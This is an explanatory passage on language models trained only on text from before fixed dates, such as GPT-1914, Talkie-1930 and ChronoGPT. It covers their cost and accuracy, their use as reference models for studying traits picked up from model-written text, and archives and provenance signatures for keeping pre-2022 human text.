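Several groups have trained models on text from before a fixed date. Most want a model that can't know the future, either to test forecasting methods fairly or to study the past. *Wieszcz-XIX*, which describes a set of Polish models limited to text from before 1918, gives an overview:

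| Model | Training text ends | Size or number |
|---|---|---|
| TiMaGPT | Each year from 2011 to 2022 | 12 small models |
| ChronoGPT | Each year from 1999 to 2024 | Yearly checkpoints |
| Ranke-4B | Several dates from 1913 to 1946 | 4 billion weights |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.24 billion weights |

A model trained only on human text from before 2022 need not cost much. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) describes GPT-1914, a model with 774 million weights trained on books published between 1880 and 1914. Training took 90 hours on eight graphics chips and cost an estimated $1,440. GPT-1914 wrote less coherently than GPT-4o, but it reproduced the style of the period much better than a modern model did.

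A small model trained only on old text knows less, even about its own period, than a large model trained on later text as well. *Chronologic* (2026) compared Talkie-1930, a model with 13 billion weights and a 1930 cutoff, with modern models on questions about the past. Talkie's base model came first in every category when the test measured the probabilities the models gave to possible answers. But when the models had to write their answers, the version of Talkie tuned to follow instructions scored 23 on knowledge questions, compared with 94 for Kimi K3 and 98 for Gemini 3.7 Flash.

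Models trained only on text up to 1913 or 1930 are poor reference models for acquired traits. They differ from a modern assistant in vocabulary, knowledge and social attitudes, so nobody could tell which differences come from model-written text. A better comparison would use two models trained the same way, one on text up to 2021 and the other on text up to 2024. ChronoGPT's yearly checkpoints come closest. A researcher could test them all for agreement with users and see whether the scores jump after 2022, though a jump could also reflect changes in which pages the later data included. Pythia and OLMo 2, the pair used in the chatbot phrase test, differ in size and many other ways besides the date of their text.

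### Who holds the archives

Several organizations already hold material for such comparisons. The Common Crawl Foundation has published snapshots of the web since 2008, and the 30 that Visokay and colleagues used as their pre-2022 controls contain very roughly 48 billion saved pages with enough text to use, many of them repeats. The Internet Archive has saved more than a trillion pages, according to Lab News. The HathiTrust Research Center supplied the books for GPT-1914. News publishers hold decades of edited articles, and *The New Pre-Nuclear Steel* proposes that these archives could become their most valuable asset.

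Open archives let anyone check that a page existed before 2022 and give small laboratories the same text as large companies. Publishers know who wrote each article, which a web crawl can't show, but if they sell access at a high price, only the richest developers will have it. A developer's private copy is convenient for its own rollbacks, but outsiders can't verify what is in it. The most useful arrangement would be for several independent bodies to keep identical copies, with the date each page was saved and a digital fingerprint that reveals later changes. Even then the collection could not stay completely fixed, because European law lets people ask for their personal data to be erased.

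Archives of text from before 2022 lack the recent knowledge that models need. Dolezal and colleagues suggest that websites could verify human authorship with cryptographic records of origin, similar to those of C2PA, a standard that attaches a signed history to a file. Archives could then keep collecting human text after 2022. The signature would prove who published a page and when, but a person could still sign text that a model wrote.
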